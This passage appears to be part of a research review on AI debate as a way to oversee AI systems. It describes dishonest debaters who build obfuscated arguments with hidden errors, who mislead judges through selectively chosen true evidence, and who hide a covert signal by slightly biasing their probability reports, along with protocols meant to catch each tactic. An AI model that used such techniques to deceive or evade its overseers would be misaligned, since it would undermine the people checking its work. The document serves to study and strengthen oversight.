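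When a model writes proofs in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, it makes its own mistakes and a program can find them. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* (2026) tested debate on miniF2F-Lean, a set of Lean mathematics problems, as well as on programming and grid puzzles. The researchers sampled many solutions and arguments and selected those that did best with the judge, instead of training the debaters.

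Adding a critic made the selected Lean solutions more accurate. Adding a rebuttal from the proposer made them less accurate, though the proposer won more often. Giving the proposer more room to reason, without debate, worked better. On the other two tasks, the rebuttal helped. The main experiment covered only 28 questions across the three tasks, and the judge had to give its verdict in a single token, so it could not work through a proof first. Arcadia Alignment measured how often the selected solutions were correct and how often they won, but not whether the critic had objected to the right line.

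## What short generated proofs leave out

In a PrOntoQA debate, the judge can read every premise, and a simple program can work out the answer. Real supervisors will often lack facts available to the system or be unable to reproduce its reasoning. Longer proofs can make the reasoning hard to reproduce, but an experimenter would have to hide some of the rules from the judge to imitate the missing facts.

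### Hiding rules from the judge

The closest existing design comes from a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues. In some of its tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. In a logic version, the judge might see only that Fae is a cat and be asked whether she is herbivorous. The debaters would have all the rules and could quote them, and a program would check the quotations.

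This would need two baselines, one in which the judge answers without seeing any of the rules and one in which it sees all of them. With the articles, every judge model, even a weak one, did best when it read the text itself instead of depending on the debaters.

Quotations could make the task too easy, though. The honest debater can quote all the rules for a five-step proof in a few dozen words. Its opponent has no valid proof to quote, so the judge would only have to choose the side whose quotations form a complete proof. Allowing fewer quotations than the proof has steps would force the debaters to choose which rules to show.

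ProofWriter's closed-world theories offer a harder test. Suppose that, in one theory, Erin is young and blue, blue people are kind, and anyone who is young and not kind is big. Nothing else could make Erin big, so "Erin is big" is false. The dishonest debater can truthfully quote that Erin is young and that young people who are not kind are big. A judge who can't see the rest of the theory has no reason to think Erin is kind until the honest debater quotes that she is blue and that blue people are kind. Well-informed advisers can also mislead people by leaving things out.

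Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge missing information, and less when the judge must revise a belief. If so, debate would probably look better with hidden rules than with visible ones, but part of the gain would come from passing facts to the judge, as with QuALITY.

### Errors that neither side can find

Anyone willing to check each line of a false PrOntoQA argument against the premises can find the error. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), describe the obfuscated-arguments problem, in which this kind of checking is impractical. They had people debate physics questions and found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both debaters knew the conclusion was wrong, but neither knew which step contained the error.

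Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two unknown primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime. The dishonest debater picks some number *X* and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above *X*, so it has no prime factors. At least one of these claims must be false, but an honest debater who could reliably say which would be able to factor the number.

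The honest debater can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere. A dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument, and the judge has trouble telling the two cases apart. In the physics debates, even honest arguments ran to dozens of claims, and the judge often needed to be at least 99 percent sure of a claim to side with the honest debater. If an argument depends on 60 independent claims and each is 99 percent certain, the chance that all of them are true is about 55 percent.

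Barnes and Christiano also give a recipe for such arguments. The debater picks a relevant claim that is probably true if its answer is right and has about a 50 percent chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It argues that the claim is true and supports the answer, then repeats the process. If the answer is wrong and the claims are independent, ten claims have about a one in a thousand chance of all being true. The argument will then almost certainly rest on some false claims, but the debater won't know which ones.

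### Prover-estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) change who has to find the error. One debater, the prover, breaks its answer into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each claim a probability of being true. The prover must then choose one of these probabilities and argue that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If neither side can find a flaw, the estimator wins.

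With RSA-2048, the estimator could give both claims a low probability. The prover could object only by showing that one of them is more likely, which it can't do without knowing something about the factors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can beat a dishonest prover on average, with computing power comparable to the prover's.

An estimator can also defeat a correct argument by giving low probabilities to many of its claims. An honest prover is guaranteed to win only if it can solve the smaller problems and its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the claims have little effect on the conclusion. Otherwise the protocol may reject a true answer, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider the safer mistake. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. The July 2026 version corrects this.

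Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, have since proposed a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. The second debater either disputes one claim or objects that the whole argument is too sensitive to single errors. Suppose a conclusion holds if most of 99 research papers support it, and the first debater claims that 66 do. If the conclusion is false, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of the 66 claims are false. A second debater who checks one at random has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a false one. If the first debater claims only 50 supporting papers, a single false claim could change the result, and the second debater might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the new protocol, the second debater can instead object that the argument is too sensitive, and the first debater then loses.

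A PrOntoQA proof is as sensitive as an argument can be, because it fails if any step fails. In a 20-step proof with one false step, a random check has a one-in-20 chance of finding it. Even a sound proof of this kind could lose under either protocol. Both papers defend this restriction by pointing out that human judgments are imprecise, so people should distrust a conclusion that depends on every one of them. Modus ponens steps don't have this imprecision, so the restriction makes less sense for formal proofs.

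ProofWriter could provide more robust arguments because some of its conclusions have many proofs. If two proofs share no steps, an error in one doesn't affect the other. An experimenter could compare conclusions that have two separate proofs with conclusions that have only one.

### Could a program generate obfuscated arguments?

A program could generate questions on which neither debater can find the error, though the arguments would no longer be short proofs. It could use 3SAT problems, which RuleTaker's rules can express. The program can first choose a true or false value for each variable and then write conditions that these values satisfy, so it knows a solution exists. The dishonest debater claims there is no solution and splits this into two claims, one that no solution makes the first variable true and one that no solution makes it false. At least one is wrong, but on a large problem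 the honest debater may have no practical way to find out which.

The experimenter would have to tell the honest debater that a solution exists. The test would also need problems with no solution, which the experimenter could identify by running a solver for longer than the debaters can. On those problems the same two claims are true, so the debater who disputes them is wrong. A judge who hears the same exchange in both cases can only guess.

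Prover-estimator debate would probably reject the argument both times, because the prover can't defend its claims even when they are true. That would be safe but not very useful. The experiment would show how many correct arguments a protocol rejects to avoid accepting false ones.

These questions would still be easier to recognise than the physics arguments, which were harder to dismiss because they looked like ordinary explanations. Barnes and Christiano doubt that the RSA example itself would defeat debate, because an honest debater could explain that factoring is hard and that failing to find an error therefore proves little. A judge could learn to be equally suspicious of large 3SAT problems.

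### Misleading a judge who gives the right verdict

A debater can also tell the truth, win the debate and leave the judge with a false impression about something else. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, but the debater also wants the judge to think that neglected maintenance caused the damage, and it can choose true evidence that suggests this. The debate still counts as a success when scored by judge accuracy, because the judge correctly decides that the bridge is unsafe.

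Holland and colleagues study this mathematically in a protocol where one debater reports a probability at each step of a long computation and the other can challenge it. The first debater shifts all its reports slightly up or down to signal which of two hidden possibilities is true. They prove that shifts below a certain size barely affect the first debater's chance of winning. The information the signal conveys grows with the number of steps and the square of the shift, until it fully reveals which possibility is true.

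Under their assumptions, the largest shift this guarantee covers is 1/2,400. Sending much of the signal would take around six million steps, ignoring constant factors. In a three-round debate, choosing which evidence to present is a far more practical way to mislead.

The proposed remedy lets the opponent challenge a persistent bias across many steps, even when each report is accurate enough alone. Checking 256 steps together would catch shifts as small as 1/2,400, and catching smaller ones would require checking more steps. The remedy gives the judge more work and stops only this kind of signal.

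Barnes and Christiano had noticed a related problem in their own debates, where a series of true claims could suggest the wrong answer. They let the honest debater challenge whether the claims together supported that answer. This protects the verdict, but it wouldn't stop someone from insinuating something about the bridge's maintenance.

PrOntoQA gives debaters little choice of evidence, because each question has only one gold proof. A theory in ProofWriter's style could offer a choice between two:

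- The bridge is cracked.
- The bridge is rusty.
- If something is cracked, it is unsafe.
- If something is rusty, it is unsafe.
- If something is neglected, it is rusty.

The rust and the cracks each prove that the bridge is unsafe. Under open-world labels, whether it is neglected is unknown, because the rule that neglected things are rusty doesn't imply that rusty things are neglected. A debater who wants the judge to suspect neglect can use the proof about rust and mention that rule without saying anything false. After the verdict, the experimenter could ask the judge whether the bridge is neglected, and compare the answers with those of judges who heard the proof about cracks. Any increase in "true" answers would show how far the judge had been misled.

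Carro and colleagues asked some human judges a second question, about a related point that the debate had not covered, to see whether a correction would carry over. These judges were right 58 percent of the time, with a 95 percent interval of 49 to 67 percent, so they may have been guessing.

### Clear sentences and slippery ones

Each template sentence has only one meaning, which prevented the ambiguity that caused half of the examined errors on TruthfulQA. Claims in real disputes are seldom this clear, and a debater can make a vague claim early on and later insist on whichever meaning is convenient. Barnes and Christiano countered this by saving a copy of the debater at the moment it made a claim. The opponent could later question the copy, which had no access to the rest of the debate and so couldn't adjust its answer to fit.

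PrOntoQA debates leave room for rhetoric because the debaters write their speeches freely, even though a program writes the premises. A dishonest debater can misrepresent its opponent or draw attention away from a weak step, but it can't exploit a vague premise.

FOLIO allows this to a limited extent, because about 49 of the validation items that Brunello and colleagues audited have more than one defensible translation into logic. An experimenter could settle on the intended reading of each of these items, check that it fits the label, and then compare debates over them with debates over the clear items. But with 49 questions and 80 percent accuracy, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points, so only a large difference would show up.

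FOLIO's sentences also had to fit first-order logic, which has no direct way to express "probably", "most experts think" or "safe enough". Much of the vagueness in real disputes comes from phrases like these. Debates about policy or research would be better for testing how judges handle that vagueness, though they would often have no certain answer.

### People as judges

All the judges in the PrOntoQA debates were language models. Carro and colleagues recently provided a comparison with human judges, on a very different task. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. One pair concerned US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s, and another topic was mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, who had three turns of up to 100 words each.

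The five experiments, which also covered consultancy and group discussion, had 507 participants recruited online. In each experiment, about half the participants started with the correct general view of the topic and half with the wrong one. Model judges made decisions both with and without being assigned such a view. The table shows accuracy before and after the debate.

| Judge | No assigned view | Assigned view |
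|---|---|---|
| People | 41% → 58% | Not applicable |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% → 79% | 52% → 51% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% → 90% | 52% → 53% |
| GPT-4o | 86% → 85% | 54% → 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% → 91% | 50% → 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% → 96% | 53% → 54% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72% → 48% | Not listed separately |

People improved the most from debate, and the gain was statistically significant. Consultancy didn't help them, with accuracy going from 51 to 49 percent. But the people who saw debates started below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so a debate that only left them unsure would also have raised their score. The percentages imply that this group had 92 people and that 53 were right at the end. The margin of error is about 10 points, so their final accuracy is not clearly better than guessing.

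Most of the stronger models could already answer many of the questions correctly, so they had little room to improve. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved significantly when the assigned views lowered their starting accuracy to about 50 percent. The contrast between people and models is therefore less sharp than the paper's title suggests. Among judges assigned the wrong view, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 4 to 20 percent but lowered GPT-5.2's from 17 to 6 percent.

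Combining several people's verdicts seemed to help. When votes were weighted by each person's confidence, group accuracy rose from 46 percent before the debates to 65 percent after them. Letting people discuss the debate before deciding had no measurable further benefit. For model judges, none of the ways of combining verdicts significantly improved accuracy.

These numbers can't safely be applied to logic proofs, because the statements tested specialised knowledge and took little reasoning. People might do better than models at spotting an evasive reply and worse at keeping track of 20 rules about invented animals. A direct test would be fairly easy to run, since six speeches of 150 words take only a few minutes to read.

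### Debaters with something to win

The debaters in the PrOntoQA experiments argued for false answers because they were prompted to. Debate theory assumes players who have learned to win, and its guarantees apply only once training has converged. Without that training, a model may lie poorly because its developers trained it to be honest. Because of this concern, Carro and colleagues required their debaters to stick to an overall position. They feared the two sides might otherwise come to agree and make the same point in different words.

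A judge who copes with a debater untrained in lying may fail against a trained one. But training might also make the honest debater better at explaining a flaw. Kenton and colleagues (2024) chose the most persuasive of several drafts, which is a weak substitute for training because it only selects among arguments the model can already write.

Kenton and colleagues trained the debaters in their August 2026 experiments on mathematics. They think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. Their word limit on critiques was one such rule, but it also left the critic less room to explain a real flaw. In another experiment, they prompted the model to behave in a misaligned way before training it. Its answers still became more accurate, and they improved more with debate than without a critic.

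Kenton and colleagues also tried training critics, using the answer key to reward them for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The critics learned slowly, and the researchers suspect this was because the judge was too inconsistent and too hard to persuade. If a judge often ignores good objections, a critic is seldom rewarded for making them.

Generated proofs would be useful for this kind of training because a program can check more than the final answer. If debaters had to quote premises by number, a program could catch invented quotations like those in the mathematics debates. It could also record, throughout training, how often the winning side had objected to a valid line. The experimenter would use these records only to measure what the debaters were learning. If debaters were rewarded for passing the checks, the experiment would no longer test what they learn from the judge.

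The choice of protocol would matter too. In an assigned-side debate, the same model defends the false answer half the time and earns a reward whenever it deceives the judge. In the 2026 design, the generator gives its own answer and the critic looks for mistakes, so neither has to defend an answer that the experimenter knows is false. An experimenter could train one model under each protocol on the same proofs, then count the false steps each produces when it has no assigned side.
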